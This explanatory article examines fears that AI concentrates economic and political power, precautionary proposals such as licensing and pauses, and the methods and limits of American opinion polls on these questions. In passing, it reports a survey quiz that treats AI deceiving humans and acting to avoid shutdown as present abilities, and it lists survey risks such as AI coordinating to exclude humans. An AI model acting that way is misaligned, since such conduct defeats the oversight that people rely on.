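# Public concern that AI concentrates power, and the precautionary policies proposed in response

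## What concentration of power and precautionary policy mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers software that writes, programs, analyses images and makes plans, work that until recently only people could do. A few companies build the most capable general systems, and most of them are subject to the laws of either the United States or China. Researchers, campaigners, politicians and many poll respondents worry that this gives too few people too much control. Some of them want governments to restrict AI development before anyone has shown that it does serious harm.

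Concentration of power is a shift that lets fewer people or organisations decide what happens to everyone else, with fewer checks on them. A precautionary policy restricts an activity before anyone has proved that it causes harm, usually by requiring the developer to show that it is safe.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the frontier developers that train them. As of late 2026, the main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Xiaomi (MiMo) are among the leaders. The Chinese firms are best known for open-weight models, meaning that they publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify the models. Which developers count as frontier is a matter of judgement and changes with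 each release.

### Economic and political concentration

Economic concentration concerns market share, wealth and control of the chips, data centres and cloud services that AI needs. Political concentration concerns control of the state, surveillance, armed force and public debate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, makes a similar distinction. It associates the advantages of holding data and computing power with corporate power, and AI surveillance and automated government with state power. It adds that democracies as well as authoritarian states have increased their spending on AI surveillance.

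Economic and political power can each be concentrated without the other. A company could dominate the AI market and still obey courts and regulators. A government could buy ordinary AI from several competing suppliers and use it to watch every journalist in the country. A poll showing that people think technology companies are too rich is therefore weak evidence that they also fear for their elections.

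Private firms can have a great deal of influence over public debate. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between AI and society, distinguishes five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (research, databases and information networks), narrative (media and social platforms), authoritative (democratic institutions, corporate governance and law) and physical (armies, police and critical infrastructure). A company whose chatbot answers the questions of millions of people has epistemic and narrative power, which has political effects even though the company holds no office.

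Money can also bring political control, and vice versa. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on Zingales's 2017 argument that a firm which dominates its market can afford to seek political influence and has good reason to do so, and that its economic and political power then reinforce each other. For relations between countries, it draws on Hirschman's 1945 observation that a large state can steer trade toward smaller partners and then exploit their dependence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 international experts, gives an example in which three large AI companies build up a critical mass of data and sell it to the government, which uses it for surveillance. The companies and the government both gain power relative to everyone else without seizing anything.

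People who worry that AI will concentrate power disagree about who would hold it. A company could set the terms on which the rest of the economy gets access to AI. The power could also belong to the company's leader, which is a different concern because employees and boards can restrain a chief executive. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that this restraint weakens as AI systems replace the employees. A head of government could use AI to escape the control of the legislature and the courts. A whole state could also outstrip all the others, and its own citizens might keep their votes while foreigners lost any say. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, treats concentration within countries and between countries as two separate dangers.

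Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, warned in a forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, against reading it as a consensus view. She wrote that people who study the subject disagree about whether to worry more about the head of an AI laboratory or a head of state, and about deliberate seizures of power or economic forces that nobody directs. Some worry about one person or a handful in charge, and others about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power.

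The profile's subject is the far end of this range, a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Telling a pollster that AI companies have too much influence is a much milder claim. At every point on the range, influence is distinct from harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such disempowerment has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail.

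### The precautionary principle

The idea of acting before proof comes from environmental law. Governments at the 1992 Rio conference on the environment agreed that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. This version leaves open who has to prove what. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), which came out of a meeting in Wisconsin, went further and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public.

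Medicines show what a shift in the burden of proof does in practice, and *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) traces the American case. Under a 1906 law, companies submitted nothing before they sold a drug, and the government had to show that a label was false and misleading before it could take the drug off the market. After 1912, the government also had to prove intent to defraud when a label made false claims of a cure. It lost its case against the seller of Banbar, a horsetail extract sold for diabetes, even though it showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken the product.

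In 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people, Congress required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act on an application within a set period, the drug was approved automatically. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962, after news spread that an FDA officer had blocked American sales of thalidomide, a sleeping pill associated with thousands of malformed babies in Western Europe. From then on, a drug could not be sold until the FDA specifically approved it, and its maker had to supply well-controlled studies of effectiveness as well as proof of safety.

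The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) cites drugs, pesticides and food additives as products that the law treats as hazardous until a business has done the scientific work to show otherwise. The Commission does not make this a general rule, and wants authorities to decide case by case whether to shift the burden of proof for other products. Officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the available science. They must also weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and choose a measure that is proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. The measure is provisional but has no fixed end date. Officials must review it as knowledge improves, and how long it lasts depends on what they learn. The Commission considers a total ban disproportionate in some cases and the only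 possible response in others.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues for shifting the burden of proof to AI developers. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent in a case over nuclear tests, in which he noted that the party creating a threat may hold most of the information about it. The paper also describes a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which states may restrict a risky activity but don't have to. Weeramantry's point is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, but it doesn't establish how much evidence is enough. Drug regulators settled that question by requiring a particular kind of study.

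The precautionary principle is also difficult to apply to the fear of concentrated power. The Commission wrote about dangers to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. A loss of political influence is a different kind of hazard, and laboratory tests cannot detect it. Precautionary proposals for AI rest mainly on safety arguments, so their effect on who holds power must be examined separately.

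### Licensing, pauses and international oversight

Licensing is a legal requirement to get a public authority's permission before training or releasing certain models. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls this approval regulation and models it on the American agencies for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Developers would make a case for safety before development begins. *Certified Safe* (2024) holds that approval regulation suits frontier AI because developers all follow much the same sequence of steps, and a regulator could place checkpoints at those steps.

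A pause means temporarily stopping or deliberately slowing the development of more capable models. One company can pause voluntarily, several can agree to pause, or a government can order a pause. It may last until a set date or until developers meet some condition, such as providing evidence that they can control the next generation of systems.

International oversight means rules, inspection or joint control of AI development by a body that answers to several states. Under lighter forms, governments would report to one another and admit inspectors. 80,000 Hours notes that some people call for a much heavier form, a single international project that would take over the most advanced development.

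Each of these measures restricts who may build AI, so each may also determine who holds power over it. Stronger government oversight of AI companies, for example, could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, according to 80,000 Hours. Critics of licensing also argue that licences protect large firms. Leaving AI unrestricted does not solve the problem either, since *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

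### How to read a poll

Much of the evidence on public concern comes from opinion polls, most of them American, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. The American polls also sample different populations. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers adults, a Fox News poll on AI regulation covers registered voters, and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) covers likely voters, whom pollsters identify by predicting who will vote.

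How the pollster found the respondents matters more than how many there were. In a probability sample, the pollster selects people at random from the whole population, with known odds. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, often by joining an online panel. Gallup, the polling company, warns that such panels completely exclude some parts of the population, and that it is hard to tell which. In a statement on online polls, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, recommends probability samples for measuring the general public's opinion.

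The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from surveying a random sample instead of the whole population. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains that with a margin of 3 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 of 100 identical surveys would land within 3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample the size of the Annenberg poll's, 1,330 adults, the margin on a result near 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,330), or about 2.7 points. But pollsters weight their data, counting some respondents more heavily so that the sample matches the population, and this makes the estimate less stable. Annenberg put that loss, called the design effect, at 1.68. Multiplying 2.7 by the square root of 1.68 gives the 3.5 points that it reported.

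Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In Pew's example, a poll of 1,067 people has a margin of 3 points, while a subgroup of 160 within it has a margin of 8. The margin on the gap between two answers to the same question is about twice the margin on either answer alone, so a 5-point lead in a poll with a 3-point margin may not be real. Small differences between parties or age groups in AI polls may not be real either.

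In *Opt-in Online Research*, Langer (2026) quotes the professional association's judgement that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. Demand Progress gave a margin of 2.4% for 2,257 likely voters reached through web panels, but that number has its ordinary meaning only if the panels' members were chosen at random.

A poll's margin of error does not account for the effect of question wording. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment from January 2003 in which 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question mentioned that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. Support for pausing AI could shift in the same way if the question mentioned lost medical advances or a lead for China. Respondents may also picture different things when asked about AI. The newsletter Second Raven compared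 two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI and found Americans nearly evenly split on benefits and drawbacks, while Pew found far more people concerned than excited.

Earlier questions also affect how people answer later ones. In December 2008, 88% of Pew's respondents said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when asked straight after a question about President Bush, compared with 78% when they were not. People may likewise express more concern about the power of AI companies if they have just answered several questions about disasters.

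Agreement bias, or acquiescence bias, is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* cites experiments in which Hill and Roberts randomly gave people opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions and found that the bias could raise the apparent prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by more than 50%. The same bias can affect a poll that asks people whether they agree or disagree that AI companies have too much power. A better design offers a choice between opposing statements and varies their order, as Pew Research Center (2026) did when it asked whether AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

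Sponsors choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. Demand Progress is a campaign group with a position on AI regulation. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, attacked an AI survey by Blue Rose Research as a messaging document for the Democratic Party because the survey's last slide identified the rhetoric that most increased support for Democrats. ITIF is also a party to the dispute. A sponsor's interest is a reason to read the full questionnaire and look for the same finding from a pollster with less at stake, though it does not make a result false.

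Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, not what they think about it. A large majority may favour licensing AI and still vote based on food prices. Pollsters measure salience best with open questions, because a list of options prompts people to name issues they would not have raised themselves. After the 2008 presidential election, 58% of respondents picked the economy from Pew's list as the issue that had mattered most to their vote, but only 35% named it when asked to answer in their own words.

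## The 2025 national survey that asked Americans about concentrated power

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey in which 2,000 American adults judged reasons for and against building very capable AI. One reason against was that it would concentrate power. The survey ran from 29 September to 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI.

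The Future of Life Institute led the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, as the magazine Humanist Perspectives notes. According to the Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it released the poll alongside a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The pollster, Bryson Gillette, is a consulting firm that sells public affairs, campaign and advocacy work as well as opinion research. Its founder, Bill Burton, was a spokesman for Barack Obama.

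### The sample and the definitions

Bryson Gillette reached people by text message and through an online panel, then weighted the answers to match the national population. It says it selected all respondents at random but does not explain how the panel recruited its members, so part of the sample may have been opt-in.

The firm reports a margin of error of ±2.2 points, the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000, so it seems not to have adjusted the margin for weighting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), an online poll of 1,004 likely voters, has a margin of 4.7 points, about one and a half times the 3.1 that the simple formula gives. If weighting reduced the 2025 survey's precision by as much, its margin would be about 3.3 points.

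Respondents read a description of each kind of AI before they answered questions about it. Expert-level AI meant systems that work towards complicated goals on their own and match skilled human experts at many different kinds of work. Examples included running a scientific project from start to finish, treating patients as well as specialist doctors and managing a company's strategy. Superhuman AI meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Such systems could improve themselves, make discoveries that human researchers could not, and plan well enough to "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations".

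Both descriptions named companies working on the technology and said that its development was controversial. For expert-level AI, respondents read that proponents expected many benefits and critics warned of significant risks. For superhuman AI, they read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Respondents also read that many AI researchers think expert-level AI could lead to superhuman AI within months or even weeks.

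This text could have pushed people towards caution. It described a system that can outmanoeuvre human organisations, which already sounds like a source of power, and respondents read this before judging whether power was a reason for concern. Measuring the text's effect would require a comparison group that had not read it. But respondents did not accept everything they read. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, although the text attributed that view to many researchers.

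### Power compared with the other risks

Some 63% of respondents called "massive concentration of wealth and power" a very good or somewhat good reason not to develop expert-level AI. For superhuman AI, 65% said the same about power going to whoever creates the technology.

Neither question separated economic from political power. The expert-level question combined wealth and power, so a person worried only about billionaires and a person worried only about elections would give the same answer. The superhuman question focused on the technology's creators, so someone who feared a government that buys its AI from others had no obvious way to say so.

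The other risks of expert-level AI scored between 59% and 64%: systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways (64%), systems coordinating with each other and excluding humans (63%), military surveillance and automated weapons (61%), mass unemployment (61%) and systems improving without human permission (59%). The results for superhuman AI were just as close together. Bryson Gillette also broke down the superhuman AI results by how much respondents knew about current AI.

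| Reason not to develop superhuman AI | All adults | High knowledge | Moderate knowledge | Low knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Concentration of power in whoever creates the technology | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Replacement of human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
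| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

Power came one point behind extinction and loss of control, a gap that rounding alone could produce. Because the same people rated every risk, the uncertainty in the gap depends on how many of them answered differently about the two risks being compared. With 2,000 respondents, a one-point gap would exceed chance only if about 5% or fewer called one risk a good reason and not the other, which is very little disagreement for risks as different as extinction and power. The survey therefore doesn't show whether power ranks above or below extinction or loss of control. Power's four-point lead over the transformation of society and values is more likely to be real.

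In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), the survey's sponsor, the Future of Life Institute, names "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons in its headline but leaves out concentration of power, which tied with replacement at 65%. The Institute includes concentration of power among the leading reasons in the text below, and cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 74% were concerned about it.

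Respondents could cite any number of risks and also approve of the benefits. Eighty-three percent called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a larger share than cited any risk. Since 63% cited concentration of wealth and power as a reason against, at least 46% of the sample must have given both answers. Their answers do not show which reason mattered more to them.

The question also did not specify whether an event had to be likely, or only terrible, to count as a good reason. A poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in October 2026 asked how high each risk was, and the answers varied much more from risk to risk. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 54% of greater economic inequality, and 33% of human extinction. People can evidently treat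 extinction as a reason for caution without thinking it a high risk. The same may be true of concentrated power, which is not among the risks that The Pulse of NH lists.

The answer scale may have confused some respondents too. It ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad", and between 20% and 25% called each risk a bad reason not to develop AI. Some of them surely wanted development to continue, but others may have meant that the risk itself was very bad, in which case the published figures understate concern.

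### Knowledge and concern

Bryson Gillette sorted respondents by how many of 16 questions about current AI abilities they answered correctly. The high-knowledge group got at least 12 right and the low-knowledge group at most seven. In the high-knowledge group, 75% called concentration of power a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the low-knowledge group.

The high group was 24% of the sample, or about 480 people, and the low group was 15%, or about 300. Their margins of error follow from those sizes:

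- High knowledge: 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 480) = 3.9 points
- Low knowledge: 1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 300) = 5.7 points

When two groups contain different people, the margin of error on the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, here √(3.9² + 5.7²) = 6.9 points. The gap is 27 points, so the 95% range runs from about 20 to 34. Making every margin one and a half times as wide, as a rough allowance for weighting, still leaves a gap of at least 16 points, so chance does not explain it.

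The knowledge test partly measured the concern it was supposed to explain, so this result does not show that learning about AI makes people fear concentrated power. The test asked whether AI can deceive humans and whether it can act to avoid being shut down, and the correct answer to both was that it already can. Anyone who thought of AI as dangerous was more likely to answer those questions correctly.

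College education was also more common in the high group (53%) than in the low group (22%), and 47% of the high group was aged 55 or over. The low group was less likely to endorse some of the benefits of AI, with 68% calling curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 91% of the high group. Part of the gap on power may therefore come from people who had no firm view of AI. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the two groups were equally likely (55%) to endorse ending disease, ageing and death as a reason to develop superhuman AI.

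Among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of AI, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning, compared with 39% of the low-scoring group. Some self-described experts have a financial stake in the industry, and others may overrate what they know. Still, the sponsor's claim that more knowledgeable people want tighter safeguards holds when knowledge is measured by test scores, but not when it is measured by self-reported expertise or work in the field.

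### What respondents wanted done

According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development and 12% opposed strong regulation. About 73% wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment, an approach close to licensing. Sixty-four percent supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe.

A separate question asked how superhuman AI should be developed. Of all adults, 30% said that nobody should ever develop it and roughly another 34% wanted proof first that it was safe and controllable, which also adds up to 64%. For expert-level AI, 17% said never and 40% wanted proof first. Because people had to pick one position, this question is better evidence of what they prefer than the questions that let them support several approaches.

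On the opposite side of that question, the Institute says that only 5% support the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Those 5% chose the answer "as quickly as possible". Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to how companies work now. Including that answer, Bryson Gillette counted 17% in favour of continuing with expert-level AI and 16% with superhuman AI. The firm's summary gives the expert-level figure as just under one in ten, which does not match its tables. Supporters of the status quo are a small minority on any of these counts, but the combined figures are about three times the Institute's 5%.

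The answers on particular policies are harder to interpret because respondents could support several at once. At least 37% must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause. Someone could consistently want a pause first and slow development afterwards. But regulating AI like software also got more support than the pause did. More than a third of respondents must have supported treating AI both like a medicine and like software, even though software companies, unlike drug makers, generally release products without asking a regulator first.

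The answers from AI and machine learning workers have the same problem. Although 52% of them supported unrestricted development, the most popular approach in that group was heavily regulated development. Some people apparently approved of whatever policy the pollster described, or of any policy that sounded better than the present one.

An earlier wording experiment suggests how large this agreement bias can be. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which covers American attitudes in 2023, reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI. When the pollsters instead asked whether people opposed it, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8 points depended on the question's wording.

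The wording of the pause question also helped the sponsor's case. It described a pause lasting until safety is proven, and opposing that can sound like accepting unsafe AI. Support was lower when people had to choose between stopping and continuing. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey of 2,064 adults from September 2026, in which 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% did not know. Leading AI executives were publicly calling for a slower pace at the time, which might have been expected to raise support for a pause above the previous year's level. Different samples may account for some of the difference, but the choice of answers probably matters more. It is safer to conclude that a plurality of Americans support a pause than to rely on the Institute's figure of two-thirds.

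Bryson Gillette also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national regulatory agencies very close behind, followed by independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth overall but first in the low-knowledge group.

These answers are consistent with a public that does not want AI companies to decide alone, but they do not show support for an international regulator with powers to inspect and forbid. A scientific organisation might only advise, and respondents could choose one because they trust scientists, without wanting to transfer any authority abroad. One in five respondents, and 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact, trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. A new authority would have trouble reassuring these people, who include many of those most worried about the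 technology.

### The October 2026 survey of voters

Pollsters had asked about AI of this kind two years before the Future of Life Institute's survey, which the institute believed to be the first large public one on the subject. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reports a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans for another think tank, the AI Policy Institute, in which 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

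Bryson Gillette asked about the subject again in a survey of 1,000 registered voters at the end of September 2026. The survey appeared in October, shortly before the midterm elections. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building such AI, and 61% believed that humans would keep little or no control over it.

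Mousicos presents the survey as Bryson Gillette's own and names no client. The firm works for paying clients, so someone else may have commissioned it, though it would be wrong to assume that the Future of Life Institute did. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, before accounting for weighting.

The 2025 and 2026 questions were too different to show whether opposition fell from 64% to 58%, even though the six-point difference is larger than its margin of error (about 3.7 points for simple random samples). In 2025, adults chose how superhuman AI should be developed, and the 64% included people who would accept it once someone had shown it to be safe. In 2026, registered voters said whether they opposed companies building it. Someone who wanted proof of safety first could reasonably answer the 2026 question either way. The differences also rule out comparing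 the 58% with the 30% who said "never" in 2025, which would suggest that opposition had nearly doubled.

The news had also changed by early October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that leaders of companies developing frontier models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump was resisting one because of competition with China. Even if the questions had been identical, respondents would have heard much more about the dangers. To measure a trend, Bryson Gillette would have to repeat the 2025 definitions and answer options with a new sample of adults. It would also have to repeat the questions about concentrated power, since opposition to superintelligence and doubt about human control don't show how many voters fear the people who would own superintelligence.

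## What other polls show about worry over AI companies' power

Bryson Gillette described AI that could outmanoeuvre human organisations before asking about concentrated power. Between March 2025 and July 2026, other pollsters asked Americans shorter questions on the subject, and majorities still expressed concern. Each pollster asked a different question, so the percentages do not show a trend.

### Questions about power itself

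The 74% that the Future of Life Institute cited comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* poll of 5–7 March 2025. YouGov asked 1,132 adult citizens how concerned they were that AI might lead to each of 15 outcomes. For "the concentration of power in technology companies", 43% said they were very concerned and 31% somewhat concerned, while 12% had little or no concern and 13% were not sure. YouGov drew the respondents from an opt-in panel and reported a margin of error of 4 points, adjusted for weighting.

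Companies' power was a widespread worry in this poll, but it ranked eleventh of the 15 outcomes, behind deepfakes (85%), the erosion of privacy (83%) and the replacement of jobs (77%). Even the lowest-ranked outcome, the reinforcement of social biases, worried 64%. Respondents were about as worried by governments as by companies, with 76% concerned about surveillance states gaining power.

The highest figure comes from CBS News (2026), which surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov on 13–15 May 2026. CBS asked whether respondents thought AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" achieve each of four aims, and 78% said yes to "give themselves more power". The same share said yes to replacing human workers, while fewer said yes to making scientific and medical advancements (71%) or making tasks easier (68%).

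Agreement bias could have raised all four figures, but it does not easily explain why respondents attributed self-interested aims to companies more often than helpful ones. At least 49% of the sample must have attributed both kinds, saying yes to power and to scientific and medical advancements. The question concerned only motives, and a person can believe that a company wants power without expecting it to get any.

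The 78% also does not show that worry grew after March 2025, because CBS News reported only yes and no answers, while YouGov let people say they were not sure. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 86% were concerned about power.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a poll of 1,002 registered voters taken on 12–15 June 2026. Voters had to choose whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. Big Tech led by 52% to 47%. In 2019, big government had led by 58% to 35%.

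Fox News calls this a 28-point reversal, which is the change in the gap between the two answers, from a 23-point lead for government in 2019 to a 5-point lead for Big Tech in 2026. The share choosing Big Tech rose by 17 points, and the share choosing government fell by 11. Up to 6 points of Big Tech's rise could have come from voters who would have picked neither in 2019, because the share giving neither answer fell from 7% to 1%.

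The margin of error is 3 points, so the 5-point lead may not be real, but the change since 2019 is far too large to be due to chance. A change of president does not explain it either, since Donald Trump was in office in both years.

Chris Anderson, one of the two pollsters, told Fox News that voters were reconsidering where power lies as AI entered daily life. He may be right, but the question was about Big Tech in general, and the poll cannot separate the effect of AI from that of seven years of arguments over social media, privacy and online speech. Of the same voters, 79% said they controlled the technology in their own lives, and 20% said it controlled them.

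Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* describes a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults from 6–13 July 2026, with a margin of error of 3.2 points. In the survey, 71% said Big Tech companies and their chief executives had too much power, and 2% said they had too little. The sponsor was the Little Tech Association, a new lobby with about 200 member companies that aims to protect smaller technology firms and check the power of the largest. Its founding members and largest funders are Y Combinator, Proton, Replit and Yelp.

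The association had an obvious reason to want this result. But YouGov found much the same in *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens in February and March that named no such sponsor. In it, 70% were very or somewhat concerned about the effects of technology on corporate power. Both polls were about technology companies in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of Amazon or Facebook rather than OpenAI or Anthropic.

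A narrower question about AI produced a lower figure. Napolitan News Service's *Strong Majority Says AI Gives More Power To Tech Companies Than Users* (2025) reports that 59% of registered voters said AI gives more power to the technology companies that create it than to the people who use it. The online survey polled 1,000 registered voters on 23–24 July 2025 and had a margin of error of 3.1 points. Voters could agree with the statement without objecting to the situation, so the result is better evidence of who they think benefits than of how worried they are.

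### Power compared with extinction and inequality

Bryson Gillette's respondents rated power and extinction almost equally as reasons against building superhuman AI, but YouGov's respondents worried more about power. In the March 2025 poll, 74% were concerned about power concentrating in technology companies, and 37% were concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. About three times as many were very concerned about power (43%) as about extinction (14%).

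When YouGov (2025) repeated the extinction question on 27–30 June, concern had risen to 43%. The 6-point rise only just exceeds the roughly 5.7-point margin of error on the change. Concern about extinction was still far below the March figure for concern about power.

The wording of the two questions probably explains the difference. People's concern about an event depends partly on how likely they think it is, but Bryson Gillette's respondents could cite extinction as a reason for caution without thinking it likely.

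The closest published item to concentrated power in the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of October 2026 was greater economic inequality, which 54% rated a high risk, compared with 33% for extinction. But inequality is an imperfect substitute for power. In its technology survey, YouGov asked a random subset of respondents about each, and found that 57% were concerned about technology's effects on economic inequality and 70% about its effects on corporate power. Evidently, some people who accept large differences in income still object to companies having too much influence.

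Older people worried more about companies' power than younger people did. In March 2025, 86% of Americans aged 65 and over were concerned about power concentrating in technology companies, compared with 63% of those under 30. In a CBS News poll, 79% of the oldest group and 71% of the youngest said that AI companies want more power for themselves.

However, young adults are not more favourable to AI in general. Gallup found in 2026 that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest increase of any age group. They may dislike AI for other reasons, so general hostility to it is a poor measure of concern about who controls it.

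### Party differences

Democrats and Republicans differed less over the power of AI companies than over what the government should do about AI. The table combines three polls with different samples. The regulation figures come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* topline report of August 2026.

| View | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies (YouGov, March 2025) | 83% | 67% | 73% |
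| AI companies encourage AI's use to give themselves more power (CBS News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 75% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, June–July 2026) | 80% | 61% | 58% |
| Government policy will probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI (CBS News, May 2026) | 80% | 76% | 47% |

Part of the partisan difference in YouGov's poll came from people who had no opinion. 8% of Democrats were not sure how concerned they were about power, compared with 14% of Republicans and 16% of independents. Among those with an opinion, 90% of Democrats, 85% of Republicans and 80% of independents were concerned.

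Republicans and Democrats differed by 8 to 10 points on power, 22 on regulation and 33 on whether policy would work. Republicans were less likely to want more regulation but more likely to trust the government to handle AI. Their party held the White House when CBS News asked the question, which may explain much of that trust. If so, the gap in trust could reverse under a Democratic president.

### Support for slowing down

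Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71% said so in an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026. The Los Angeles Times later reported another poll in which a majority agreed.

Far fewer people choose a halt when a pollster also offers the option of carrying on. In the Politico survey of September 2026, fewer than half chose a halt. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want companies to slow down, test more or publish more without wanting them to stop.

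Support for a pause also differed between surveys in 2023, after the open letter that called for one. One American survey found 51% in favour, and others found between 58% and 61%. The pollsters used different samples as well as different wordings, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The gap is large enough to matter in a political argument because 51% is only a bare majority.

Concern about AI rose sharply before the current debate over slowing it down. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, shortly before the first of those surveys, so its spread over the following months may explain part of the rise. The share has since stayed between 50% and 52%,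 and was 52% in June 2026.

YouGov's figures moved at a different time from Pew's. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while Pew's measure hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. YouGov uses an opt-in panel and Pew recruits its panel by random sampling, which could explain some of the disagreement. The two also measure different attitudes, and people can become more pessimistic about AI's effects on society while their feelings about AI in daily life stay the same.

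People seem to distinguish AI's effects on society from its effects on their own lives. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, 46% expected negative effects on society but only 28% expected them on their own lives. Concentrated power is largely a harm to society, and few people would notice it in daily chatbot use, so questions about personal experience of AI are likely to miss it.

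### Support for regulation

Poll results are more consistent on regulation than on pauses. Quinnipiac University (2025) found in April 2025 that 69% of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, while 15% disagreed. A year later, YouGov found that 75% wanted more regulation of AI and 4% wanted less. The share wanting more had risen slightly from 71% in March 2025, but the share wanting much more had risen from 41% to 48%.

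The strongest evidence comes from Annenberg, which uses a probability-based panel and interviewed most of the same people twice. It asked whether the government had done too little, too much, or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March 2026, 65% said too little, and in June and July, 68% did.

Annenberg tested this change in two ways. Comparing everyone in one wave with everyone in the other gave a rise of 2.5 points, with a 95% range of -2.1 to 7.2. Averaging the change in each person's answer among the 1,241 people who took part both times gave a rise of 3.4 points, with a range of -0.3 to 7.1. The second range is narrower because comparing people with themselves removes differences between the samples. Demand for regulation was high in both waves, but both ranges include zero, so it may not have grown.

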